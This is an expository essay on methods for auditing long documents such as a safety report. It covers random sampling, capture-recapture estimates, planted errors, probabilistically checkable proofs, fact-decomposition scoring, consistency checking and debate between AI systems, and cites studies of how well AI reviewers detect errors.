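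If more than 3% of the claims were false, a clean sample would come up less than one time in twenty. The official can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the claims, or about 60, are false. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which the upper limit on the error rate after *n* clean checks is about 3/*n*. An exact calculation, which allows for the report having only 2,000 claims, lowers the limit slightly, to 57 false claims.

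The official has to draw the 100 claims one by one from the whole report because errors tend to cluster. Suppose a careless author got all 50 claims in one chapter wrong. Checking two whole chapters chosen at random would be more convenient and also cover 100 claims, but it would miss that chapter 95% of the time. Checking 100 claims drawn at random from the whole report would miss all 50 errors only about 7% of the time.

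### Ruling out a single fatal error

A limit on the error rate is useful when each false claim does a little damage, but in a safety report, one wrong claim about a shutdown system could overturn the conclusion. A sample of 100 of the report's 2,000 claims has a 95% chance of missing any particular claim. A clean sample therefore gives the official good grounds to think the report is mostly accurate, but almost none to think it is free of an error that would overturn its conclusion.

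More ingenious sampling does not get round this, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*. They study searches that select documents for people to read, for example in a lawsuit, and ask how many relevant documents a search left behind. The same mathematics applies to false claims in a report. To rule out *m* or more of them among *N* claims, with a risk δ of being wrong, it is enough to check

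*n* = *N*(1 − δ^(1/*m*))

claims at random and find nothing wrong. For 2,000 claims and a 5% risk, the formula gives these numbers:

| False claims to rule out | Random checks needed, all clean |
|---|---|
| 60 or more | 98 |
| 20 or more | 279 |
| 10 or more | 518 |
| 5 or more | 902 |
| 2 or more | 1,553 |
| Any at all | 1,900 |

The number of checks grows roughly in proportion to *N*/*m*, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that every valid method needs about that many. If someone hides *m* false claims at random places in an otherwise flawless report of *N* claims, each check has about an *m*/*N* chance of hitting one. Until the number of checks approaches *N*/*m*, the reviewer has probably seen only true claims, just as in a flawless report, and so has to give both reports the same verdict. Using earlier results to choose the next claim doesn't help, because those results are all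 clean. An official who accepts a 5% risk of passing a report with one false claim, and a 5% risk of not passing a flawless one, would have to check at least 1,800 claims on average.

### Choosing claims by risk

That proof covers methods that have to work wherever the false claims are. An official who knows which claims matter most can do better at finding a fatal error. Suppose the safety conclusion depends mainly on 200 critical claims, and the official can make 300 checks. The table compares two ways of allocating them, assuming for now that the specialists recognise every false claim they check.

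| | 300 claims at random | All 200 critical claims, plus 100 others at random |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that may remain if every check is clean (95% limit) | About 20 | About 53, none of them critical |
| Chance of finding a fatal error among the critical claims | 15% | 100% |
| Chance of finding a fatal error elsewhere | 15% | 6% |

The mixed plan is more likely to find a fatal error if the chance that the error is among the 200 critical claims is above 10%, their share of the report. It loses this advantage only if the official's list of critical claims is no better than a random list. However, the mixed plan sets a looser limit on the total number of errors.

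The official still needs the 100 random checks, because checking only the critical claims supports no statistical conclusion about the other 1,800. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing two cases in which the checked part is identical. In one, the rest is flawless, and in the other, all of it is wrong. The checks give the same results in both cases, so any limit the official derives from them has to allow for the worst case. The official may still believe the other claims are fine because the critical ones were, but that belief rests on judgement about how the authors work.

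A plan can also sample every group of claims and check more claims in the riskier groups. The official works out an upper limit on the error rate in each group, then averages the limits, weighted by group size. Each limit has some chance of being wrong, and those chances add up, so each limit needs a somewhat higher confidence level than it would alone.

### Certificates for what a screening missed

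When an AI system screens a document first, it is easy to overlook the need to sample the claims it passed. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 600 of the 2,000 claims as doubtful, and specialists check only those. However many of the 600 prove false, the results put no limit on how many of the other 1,400 are false.

In a larger case from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review and leaves out 70,000. An auditor reads 300 of the excluded sentences, chosen at random, and none is relevant. With 97.5% confidence, the search has missed at most 853 relevant sentences. If the auditor had found one relevant sentence, the limit would have been 1,287, and with two it would have been 1,668.

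A limit of 853 missed sentences could be good or bad, depending on how many relevant sentences the search found. The auditor also reads 500 of the selected sentences and finds that 100 are relevant, which puts the number of relevant sentences in the selected set at 4,983 or more. The search then caught at least 4,983 out of 5,836, or about 85%, with 95% confidence that both limits hold. When relevant items are rare, a small number of misses can be a large share of them. If 1% of a collection is relevant, a search guaranteed to miss no more than 0.5% of the collection could still miss half of the relevant items.

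These guarantees hold only if the auditor decides what to test, and how to sample it, before seeing any results. If the sample turns up errors and the authors revise the report in response, the auditor needs a fresh sample to certify the new version, because the revision fixed precisely the errors in the old sample.

The guarantees also depend on reviewers recognising a false claim when they check it, and in the experiments with planted errors they often did not. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the upper limit on the error rate by the lowest detection rate for any error. For the official's 100 clean checks, a detection rate of 30% raises the limit from about 60 false claims to about 197. A rate of 81%, the best in the AI tests, would raise it to 73.

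Those figures are still too optimistic, because the 30% and 81% are averages and the correction requires a minimum. If reviewers almost never notice some kind of error, the minimum is close to zero and the limit becomes useless.

### Comparing independent reviewers

Ecologists estimate how many deer live in a forest by catching and marking some, releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a large share of the second batch is marked, the population is probably small. Software engineers have adapted this *capture-recapture* method to inspections. Each reviewer's reading counts as a round of trapping, and a fault that two reviewers report separately as a recapture.

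Suppose two specialists read the same chapters without consulting each other. One finds 30 faults, the other finds 24, and 12 faults appear on both lists. The estimated total is

*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂)/*m* = (30 × 24)/12 = 60,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each reviewer found and *m* is the number they both found. The reasoning is that the second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30 faults, which is 40%. If that reviewer also found 40% of all the faults, the 24 on their list are 40% of 60. The two lists together contain 42 different faults (30 + 24 − 12), so an estimated 18 remain unseen.

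The method is attractive because nobody has to know the reviewers' detection rates in advance. The reviewers may differ in skill, but they have to work independently. The method also assumes that each reviewer is as likely to find one fault as another, but some real faults are easier to find than others.

Suppose the chapters contain 100 faults, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 are hard. The first reviewer finds 60% of the easy faults, the second finds 45% of them, and each finds 10% of the hard ones. On average, they will again report 30 and 24 faults. Both will find the same 10.8 easy faults but only 0.6 hard ones, so the overlap is 11.4 and the estimated total is about 63. By this estimate, about 20 faults are still unseen, but the real number is about 57.

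The general formula makes the direction of the error clear. If *a* and *b* are the two reviewers' average detection rates, the estimate comes out at roughly

true total × *ab*/(*ab* + *c*),

where *c* is the covariance between their detection rates across the faults. It is positive when faults that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. In the example, *ab* is 0.072 and *c* is 0.042, which gives 63% of the true total. In the extreme case, faults that neither reviewer could ever find have no effect on any of the numbers in the calculation. There could be forty of them or four thousand, and the estimate would be the same.

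The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on arithmetic and the other on citations, they will find few of the same faults, and the formula will produce a large estimate of unseen faults from that small overlap. The calculation is therefore unsuitable when reviewers are assigned different questions. It is impossible under the original plan for the safety report, because each of the forty specialists reads a different chapter and no two lists can overlap. To use it, the official would need to send some chapters to a second specialist.

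### How well the estimates work

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) is the most thorough test among these studies. It used data from two NASA experiments in which software professionals searched requirements documents for defects. The documents were 16 to 27 pages long and contained 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight people read each one. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared each team's estimate with the known number of defects.

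Briand and colleagues tested six estimators of the total number of defects in a document. Some allow for differences between reviewers, some for differences between defects, and one for both. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four reviewers, no estimator met the study's fairly lenient standard of a typical error of no more than 20% and no extreme failures. With three reviewers, an estimator called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, had a median error of −27%. Other estimators came closer on average but were occasionally far off, and one estimate for a team of three was fifteen times the true number.

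With four or more readers, the estimators that allow for some defects being harder to find than others did best, and Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife. They also tried correcting the estimates using the typical error from earlier inspections, but this had theoretical limits that the data confirmed. They cite another study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found. The median error of those guesses was zero, which suggests that a formula is not necessarily better than a reviewer's own impression, although a median of zero can hide large errors in both directions.

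In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam similarly concluded that the method underestimates because software inspections do not fully meet its assumptions. To correct for this, they grouped faults by how many reviewers had found them and made a separate estimate for each group. They tested this on a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes. One way of grouping improved the estimate but left it too low, while another made it too high.

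Few organisations can pay four specialists to read the same chapter, but running four AI reviewers is cheap. However, AI reviewers may all have trouble finding the same faults. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, for example, all the systems missed the same seven errors, so comparing their lists could not have revealed those errors.

### Planting errors

Planted errors can be used to estimate how many real faults remain, as well as to measure a detection rate. Mills proposed this estimate in 1972, according to Briand and colleagues.

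Suppose the official adds 50 false claims to the safety report, keeps the list secret, and sends the report out for review. The specialists report 20 of the planted errors and 28 genuine ones. They found 40% of the planted errors, so if they found genuine errors at the same rate, the report contained

28/0.4 = 70

genuine errors, of which 42 remain. The official then removes the planted errors before anyone relies on the report.

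Finding 20 of only 50 planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 55%, which would put the number of genuine errors between 51 and 106. Planting more errors would narrow the range but make the report harder to review.

The weak point is the assumption that planted and genuine errors are equally easy to find. Musa and co-authors, as reported by Briand and colleagues, object that planted software defects are much easier to find than genuine ones. If the specialists caught 40% of the planted errors but only 20% of the genuine ones, the 28 genuine errors they found would come from a total of 140, and 112 would remain instead of 42. Planted errors are also limited to the kinds that people think to plant.

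Even so, planting errors is a good way to find out which errors a review process misses. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) used it to test an AI auditor in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, which proposes publishing research as a structured package with separate files for the claims, the experiments, the code and a record of failed approaches. The auditor reads a package and judges whether the evidence supports the claims, without running any code. The researchers planted one error of each of five types in each of 23 packages, 115 errors in all.

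| Planted error | Found |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim reworded to go far beyond its evidence | 23 of 23 |
| A claim in favour of an approach that the package records as a dead end | 23 of 23 |
| A claim from which the researchers removed the conditions that would prove it wrong | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment that cites a claim that doesn't exist | 5 of 23 |

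Overall the auditor found 95 of the 115 errors, or 83%, but that average is of little use because the detection rate varied widely even between similar errors. The auditor caught every claim that pointed to a missing experiment but only 22% of the experiments that pointed to a missing claim, which is nearly the same mistake. Liu and colleagues explain that it started from the claims and followed each one to its experiments, so it never listed the experiments that no claim led to. If half of the errors in real packages were experiments pointing to missing claims, the auditor would catch about 60% of all errors.

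The gap is easy to close, because a program can look up every cross-reference in both directions, and Liu and colleagues already use a simple program to check the format of their packages. But without the planted errors, an organiser who saw the auditor's long, detailed reports would have had little reason to suspect the gap.

The perfect scores also call for some caution. By the same calculation as for the random sample, 23 successes out of 23 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 12%. The exaggerated claims followed a template that made them universal, and a real author's exaggerations would probably be subtler. The benchmark also counted only whether the auditor reported the planted error, not how many false alarms it raised.

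Liu and colleagues also found a problem in the auditor's scores. In 22 packages, the auditor flagged the dead-end claim as a critical finding but still gave the package 3 or 4 out of 5 for how well its claims agreed with the research record, although its instructions called for 1 or 2. An official who combined the scores without reading the findings would have missed errors that the auditor had caught.

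### Proofs that a few random checks can verify

A single false claim in a long report is hard to find with any of the three methods because it occupies only one place. Formal proofs can avoid this problem. In 1991, László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy showed in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* how to rewrite any formal proof so that a checker can verify it by reading a few randomly chosen places. Researchers now call such proofs *probabilistically checkable*.

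The rewriting relies on a property of polynomials. Suppose a proof consists of 2,000 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1,999 takes those numbers as its values at the points 1 to 2,000. The author writes out this polynomial's values at a million points, using arithmetic modulo a prime slightly above a million to keep the values small. Two different polynomials of degree at most 1,999 can agree at no more than 1,999 points, so changing even one of the original numbers changes at least 99.8% of the million values. In the original list, a random look would find a single altered number one time in 2,000.

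A real checker has no correct version to compare with, so it carries out two tests:

1. It checks that the values really do come from a polynomial of low degree, apart from a few stray errors. It reads values along a randomly chosen line and sees whether they fit together. Otherwise, a dishonest author could fill the table with whatever values would pass the other test.
2. It checks that the polynomial represents a valid proof. The rules of logic become equations, each of which has an error of zero if a step is correct. The checker considers the sum of all these errors, each multiplied by a random weight. One wrong step is enough to make the sum differ from zero almost every time, and the encoding lets the checker test the sum by reading a few more values.

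The actual construction uses polynomials in several variables, which can encode a long proof while keeping the degree low, so the checker needs only a few values from each line. The number of places it reads grows as a power of the logarithm of the proof's length, far more slowly than the length itself. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and other researchers proved the PCP theorem, which reduced the number of bits the checker reads to a constant, however long the proof. If a wrong proof has at most an even chance of passing one round of checks, it has less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten independent rounds.

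This is consistent with the result of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari that ruling out *m* faults among *N* items takes about *N*/*m* checks. One wrong step in the original proof causes faults in a large share of the places in the rewritten version, so *m* is a large fraction of *N* and *N*/*m* is small.

The method requires a complete formal proof, which the author then rewrites in a longer form. The checker can miss small changes in the theorem's statement unless the statement is also encoded with an error-correcting code. Someone still has to read the full statement and decide whether it is the right thing to prove.

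Ordinary prose has neither of the properties that make this work. No set of equations defines when one paragraph of a safety report follows from another, and a mistake in one place need not alter anything elsewhere. If chapter 12 gives a failure rate of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the other 399 pages can be exactly the same as if the figure were right. Authors could derive each important figure in two independent ways, so that a slip in one derivation would make the results differ. But this would not reveal an error in a measurement that both derivations use.

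## Faults that no single part contains

Sampling and planted errors work best for faults confined to one place, such as a wrong figure. A *whole-level fault* lies in how the parts of an artefact relate, or in what is missing, rather than inside any one part. Even if forty specialists each reviewed a chapter of the safety report perfectly, the report could still reach the wrong conclusion. The table gives an invented example of each of seven kinds of whole-level fault.

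| Whole-level fault | Example in the safety report |
|---|---|
| Contradiction between chapters | In chapter 5 the backup pump starts within 30 seconds. In chapter 22 it takes 90. |
| A term that changes meaning | In chapter 8 a "failure" is a complete stop. Chapter 30 uses the failure rate from chapter 8 as if it also covered partial stops. |
| Circular support | The pressure limit in chapter 9 rests on the valve size in chapter 17, and the valve size rests on the pressure limit. |
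| The same evidence counted twice | Chapters 11 and 26 each confirm that a seal is sound. Both rely on one test. |
| A needed topic that is absent | The site is next to a river, and no chapter deals with flooding. |
| An assumption that no part meets | The analysis in chapter 14 holds only if someone inspects a valve every month. No chapter provides for inspections. |
| True statements that imply something false | "The operator replaced the sensors. False alarms fell by half." Both sentences are true, but the alarms fell first. |

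In the first example, one of the two start-up times must be wrong, so a specialist who knew the pump might notice, but one with only the chapter would have no reason to doubt the figure. In the last example, no sentence is wrong.

Researchers have studied these faults closely in automatic fact-checking, a form of decomposed review in which a program splits a long text into small claims, checks each one and combines the results into a score.

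### Scoring a text fact by fact

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the best-known scores of this kind to measure the accuracy of biographies written by AI models. Even a single sentence was too large to judge as simply true or false, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not.

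Their method therefore splits a text into *atomic facts*, short sentences with one piece of information each. A person or an AI model then checks each fact against a trusted source. The FActScore of a text is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports:

FActScore = (number of atomic facts that the source supports) / (number of atomic facts in the text).

ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023. The formula gives every fact equal weight, so a safety report with one false claim in 2,000 would score 99.95% even if that claim concerned the shutdown system. Min and colleagues point out that the formula also ignores omissions, so leaving out an important topic doesn't lower a text's score.

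A high score is also misleading when true facts add up to a false text. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that this happens often. When they asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an openly available model, for a biography of Dick Hanley, it merged two men of that name into one. Wikipedia has separate pages for them, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970.

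A shortened version of the biography might contain three atomic facts:

1. Dick Hanley was a swimmer.
2. Dick Hanley was born in 1936.
3. Dick Hanley died in 1970.

The swimmer's page supports the first two facts and the other man's page supports the third, so the score is 3/3, or 100%. But a reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in 1970.

Chiang and Lee corrected the score by grouping the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person and checking each group against one person's page. All three facts about Hanley fall into one group, which scores 2/3 when checked against the swimmer's page alone.

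To see how often models merge different people into one, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They gave each model five Wikipedia passages per name and asked it for a biography. Annotators then used both methods to score 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | Score with facts grouped by person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
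| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9% | 83.2% |

The correction reverses the order of the last two models. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but it was worse than Tulu at telling people apart. These models are now old, and Chiang and Lee chose names that are easy to confuse, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary text. The scoring method would miss the same kind of error with any model. In the safety report, it would not detect that "failure" has different meanings in chapters 8 and 30.

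### True events in a misleading order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested the last kind of fault in the table. They built 1,303 cases in which every event is true and only the order is wrong:

1. They took a correct summary of a television episode or a literary text.
2. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, split the summary into separate events in the order in which they happened.
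3. A program shuffled the events by a set amount.
4. The model wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as though it followed the one before.

In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and the couple later break up. In the reordered version, Amy's outing with another man comes before the violence and appears to have provoked it.

Zheng and colleagues then measured how reliably different methods rated the correct summary above the reordered one, where guessing would score 50%. FActScore scored 50.45%, and could hardly have done better because both versions contain nearly the same atomic facts. A method that checked whole sentences scored 56.63%. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.23% when it read the whole summary and gave it one score. The FActScore test also used GPT-4o-mini, so the gap of about 14 points comes from splitting the text, not from a weaker model.

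They also designed a score, DoveScore, which checks the individual facts and then compares the order of events with the source. It averaged 65.25%, only one point above the overall judgement, and did slightly worse than the best overall judge on the most lightly shuffled texts. Checking the order recovers about what splitting the text lost, but it doesn't help with the other six kinds of fault.

All the judges in this test were small or are now outdated, and an AI model wrote the misleading summaries. Current models may do considerably better at reading the whole text, but that would not improve a score based only on separate facts.

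### Splitting a text more carefully

*TriQua* (2026) reports that splitting a text and checking the pieces was still the dominant approach to long texts in August 2026. Some methods try to keep more of the context in each piece. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about the impeachment of Andrew Johnson, which set a precedent that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements. No short fact taken from that sentence conveys its point, so the method keeps the qualifying phrases and reads neighbouring sentences to work out what each claim refers to.

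*TriQua* explains that with larger pieces, one wrong year makes the whole claim count as false, even if the rest is right. In another approach, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model list the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time order and contrast, before splitting it.

A false "because" can join two true facts, as in Chiang and Lee's example that Tokyo has 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. In *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) found that existing methods had no dedicated check for cause and effect, and built a first one that compares the chains of events in a claim with those in the evidence.

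These improvements mostly protect relations within a sentence or between neighbouring sentences, and do not compare chapter 5 with chapter 22. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and related problems, and found no accepted test of whether splitting a claim preserves its truth. They describe one 2026 benchmark, LoReFact, that assesses a claim's logical structure separately from its factual content. But better logic cannot answer an objection they report from Chan and co-authors, that a claim can follow from its premises and still mislead because readers infer more than the premises support. The sentences about sensors and false alarms would pass any purely logical check.

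### Finding contradictions in long documents

AI models can be very good at spotting contradictions when they have the right material to compare. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a model trained to compare X-ray reports with evidence from the image. The model caught 98.0% of contradictions and 97.4% of omissions, and wrongly flagged 0.6% of consistent items.

Models do less well when they have to find the related passages themselves. *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents* (2026) tested six models, which were relatively good at checking headings and scope statements but much worse at checking whether a term kept its formal definition throughout the document. They also struggled to match citations in the text with the reference list in another section.

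*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) tested models on sets of about 30 short claims with a few planted conflicts. The models had to find the largest subset of claims that could all be true. On claims built from small edits to Wikipedia, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the valid claims, and about a third of the claims it kept should have been removed. On a second dataset, where the conflicts were often simpler, it kept 98% of the valid claims and almost no invalid ones. Recognising that a set contains a conflict is evidently easier than identifying which claims are responsible. Stronger models have been released since, but these sets were also far smaller than a set of 2,000 claims.

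A model may detect a contradiction while reasoning but omit it from its answer. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark for openly available models, leaves open whether this happens.

The instructions can also exclude some faults from the check. *TVIR* (2026) prompts an AI judge to count the contradictions in a research report, but to ignore all problems with citations, and to ignore inconsistent terms unless they lead to a direct contradiction. Both exclusions make the count more precise, but a report with no contradictions by this measure could still use "failure" in two senses or cite the same test twice as separate evidence.

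### Comparing the parts in pairs

One remedy is to have reviewers read every chapter alongside every other chapter. Forty chapters form 780 pairs (40 × 39/2). Each pair is about 20 pages long, so the reviewers would read about 15,600 pages. With 50 claims in each chapter, each comparison would cover 2,500 pairs of claims. If reviewers raised a false alarm in 5% of the comparisons, the official would have to investigate about 39 false alarms.

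Sorting the passages first can reduce the work. *Lost in Stories* (2026) describes a checker for long AI-written stories. It extracts passages that are likely to conflict, groups them under five headings, such as timeline and characterisation, and then compares them in pairs. An organiser could do the same for every statement about the backup pump. The checker compares only the passages it extracts, so a statement that looks harmless during extraction is never compared with the others.

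Even a perfect comparison of every pair misses conflicts that involve three or more parts. Suppose three chapters of the safety report contain these claims:

- The emergency supply delivers at most 10 megawatts.
- During an outage, the cooling pumps continuously draw 6 megawatts from the emergency supply.
- During an outage, the ventilation continuously draws 5 megawatts from the emergency supply.

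Any two of these can be true, but not all three, because the pumps and ventilation together need 11 megawatts. Checking every group of three chapters would take 9,880 comparisons and still leave larger groups unchecked.

He et al. prove that checking claims in pairs cannot guarantee consistency, because for any *N* of at least 3 there is a set of *N*(*N* − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is compatible but the whole set is not. For example, a document might say that four pumps each run on one of three power lines, and claim of every two pumps that they run on different lines. Any two of these six claims can be true together, but all six cannot, because at least two of the pumps must share a line.

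In the worst case, a conflict involves every part. Suppose there are forty valves, each open or closed, and each of the forty chapters states whether one valve is in the same position as the next or the opposite one. The last chapter compares the fortieth valve with the first. All forty statements can be true only if the number of "opposites" is even. Any 39 of them are compatible, so a reviewer who had read all but one chapter could not have found the conflict.

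Real reports rarely contain anything so intricate, but the proof also shows that reviewing two halves separately is unsafe, because each half can be consistent while the two together are not. He and his colleagues use this fact in a search method that needs far fewer checks than comparing every pair. A model first judges whether the whole set of claims is consistent. If it isn't, the method tests each half. If neither half alone contains a conflict, the method includes one half in every check while narrowing down the other, then does the reverse.

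With a perfect judge, this would isolate a conflict between two of the 2,000 claims in a few dozen questions, instead of about two million comparisons. On the Wikipedia claims, the method raised the share of valid claims that Opus 4.6 kept from 57% to 97%. On the other dataset, where the model was already accurate, the method made the results slightly worse. It depends on the model judging large sets correctly. If the model wrongly passes all 2,000 claims at the first step, the search never begins. Most of the test conflicts also involved only two claims, so they provide little evidence about conflicts like the one over emergency power.

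Comparing chapters in pairs does not reveal a topic missing from every chapter. It also misses circular support that runs through three or more chapters, because no pair contains the whole circle.

### Matching what each part needs and provides

Computer scientists often verify a large program by *assume-guarantee reasoning*. For each component, they write down what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees. They prove separately that each component meets its guarantees when its assumptions hold, and then check that other components or the program's environment satisfy every assumption. The lists of assumptions that Parnas and Weiss had designers write for the A-7E software served a similar purpose.

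The same lists could be drawn up for a report by its chapter authors:

| Chapter | Relies on | Provides |
|---|---|---|
| 14, pressure vessel | Cooling water within 30 seconds | Pressure stays below the limit |
| 22, cooling system | Backup power within 10 seconds | Cooling water within 60 seconds |
| 31, backup power | Fuel on site for seven days | Backup power within 10 seconds |

Chapter 14 needs the water before chapter 22 provides it. If no other chapter provides for the fuel, that assumption is unmet. All three chapters could be free of errors and have their specialists' approval, because each analysis is correct if its assumptions hold.

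If each chapter relies on ten things, the official has 400 items to look up, which is much less work than comparing 780 pairs of whole chapters. A program can also follow the links from item to item and report circular support of any length. The overall safety conclusion should have its own row. If it relies on protection from flooding and no chapter provides that, the missing topic shows up as an unmet assumption.

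The method fails when authors leave an assumption off the list, which is most likely when they take it for granted. It also fails when two lists use the same word in different senses. Kekatos and colleagues use the sentence "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025" to show how much a short claim can leave unspecified. To check it, a reader needs to know the population, exact period, measure and data version. Entries in the lists need the same detail, or a "failure rate" from chapter 8 will appear to match a differently defined "failure rate" in chapter 30.

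Looking up each item separately also misses the conflict over emergency power. The supply provides 10 megawatts. The pumps need 6 and the ventilation needs 5, so each passes on its own, but together they need 11. Someone has to add up the demands on anything that several chapters share. Where the entries are numerical, software called a constraint solver can check them all together and identify a minimal group of entries that cannot all be true. Kekatos and colleagues warn that its result applies to the formulas and not to the original sentences. If someone translates a sentence into the wrong formula, the solver can produce a valid proof about the wrong claim.

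Little is known about how well these lists work for ordinary documents. Kekatos and colleagues found many guarantees for single components of fact-checking systems but no framework that combines them into a guarantee for a published verdict. They suggest assume-guarantee contracts as a first step towards such a framework. Even a complete set of lists would not show that true statements were arranged in a misleading order, because the lists record what the chapters establish and not how a reader will understand them.

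### Modelling how claims and sources relate

A program can estimate how likely a claim is to be true using everything related to it, instead of marking each claim true or false by itself. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) does this for claims and the sources that bear on them. A claim starts with a 50% probability of being true and a reliable source with 99%. A language model then estimates whether each source supports or contradicts the claim, and how strongly.

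In their example, one source supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both sources are certainly reliable, the weight for "true" is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability is therefore

0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31,

or 0.32 with the 1% doubt about each source included. Marinescu and colleagues then add a third source that contradicts the second. The second source now counts for less, and the claim's probability rises to 0.59. A checker that took each source separately would have missed this, because the third source has no bearing on the claim itself.

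The fullest version of the model relates every claim to every source and the sources to each other. If each of the 2,000 claims in the safety report cited five new sources, there would be 10,000 sources, about 20 million claim-source pairs, and about 50 million pairs of sources.

The model does not link claims directly to each other. The two start-up times for the backup pump could therefore both stay at 50% if no outside source covers that pump, and many facts about a particular plant appear only in its own documents. An organiser could add these links, but that would mean about two million more pairs.

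The model also still double-counts repeated evidence. If a single source supports a claim with probability 0.8, the model gives the claim a probability of about 0.8. Adding a second source that merely repeats the first raises this to about 0.94. The model can record that the two sources are equivalent, but this does not cancel the double counting. The model also does not account for missing topics, because it only assesses claims that someone made.

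### A reviewer for the whole argument

The remaining remedy is to make one reviewer responsible for how the parts fit together. That reviewer can check whether the conclusion follows from the chapters and whether the order of presentation misleads, much as an engineer may reject code that passes all its tests.

Some evidence suggests that keeping the whole text in view helps AI reviewers. One system that Nguyen and colleagues tested keeps a running summary as it reads a paper. It found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the planted errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than the same models did when asked directly for a review. The gain was only 1.5 points for small changes to formulas, which take less context to spot.

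*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) compared a divided system with a single model that read everything at once, using 102 questions that each came with several long reports or papers. In the divided system, a separate AI agent searched each document and a stronger model combined the findings. The divided system scored 58.1 out of 100, compared with 68.0 for the single model, and cost 38% as much.

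Lost connections between documents probably do not explain the whole gap. The agents that searched the documents ran on a cheaper model, and the divided system trailed by at least 12 points even on questions that asked for a single fact. A model can also have every document in view and still give incomplete or wrong answers, as the score of 68.0 shows.

To notice what is missing, an overall reviewer needs something to compare the report with. In Litvak's test, the seven planted errors that every AI system missed were all deletions. The X-ray model caught 97.4% of omissions because it had evidence of what the report should contain. The official could get some of the same benefit by having the overall reviewer list, before opening the report, the topics that the safety conclusion requires. A reviewer who reads the chapters first may not question which topics they cover.

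The main difficulty for a human reviewer is reading 400 pages across many fields. Reading only the chapter summaries would save time but would hide any mistakes in the underlying text, as it did for Wu's raters. Even someone who reads every page can easily miss details such as the pump's two start-up times, which are 17 chapters apart and each look unremarkable.

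## Settling a long argument by following one disputed path

An official who cannot read 400 pages could ask two AI systems that have read them to argue about the conclusion. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through such debates on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The debaters take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

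In *recursive debate*, the version best suited to long documents, one debater defends a conclusion by splitting it into subclaims. The other picks a subclaim to dispute, and the defender splits that one further. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim that a person can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how following one disputed path could settle an argument about a large code change. The opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input, and the defender traces through the function to show that it doesn't. The opponent disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

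### One claim out of a thousand

Suppose the safety report's conclusion rests on 1,000 basic claims. The defender splits the conclusion into ten subclaims, and the opponent disputes the one about cooling during a power cut. The defender splits that into ten narrower claims, and the opponent disputes the one about how fast backup power starts. The defender splits that into ten basic claims, and the opponent disputes the claim that the starter battery passed its last test. The official has read 30 statements and only has to check this last claim against the test record.

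That single check settles the whole argument if three premises hold:

1. Whenever a claim is false, at least one of the subclaims offered for it is false.
2. The opponent can find a false subclaim at each level.
3. The judge can recognise a false basic claim.

If these premises hold, a false conclusion always leads the judge to a false basic claim. So if the battery did pass its test, the conclusion must be true, even though the official never looked at the other 999 claims.

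The first premise fails if the defender leaves something out. If none of the ten subclaims mentions flooding, all ten could be true of an unsafe plant. The opponent therefore also needs the right to dispute whether the subclaims together support the conclusion. An opponent who has read the whole report can then raise faults that no chapter reviewer would see, such as a missing topic or true statements that imply something false.

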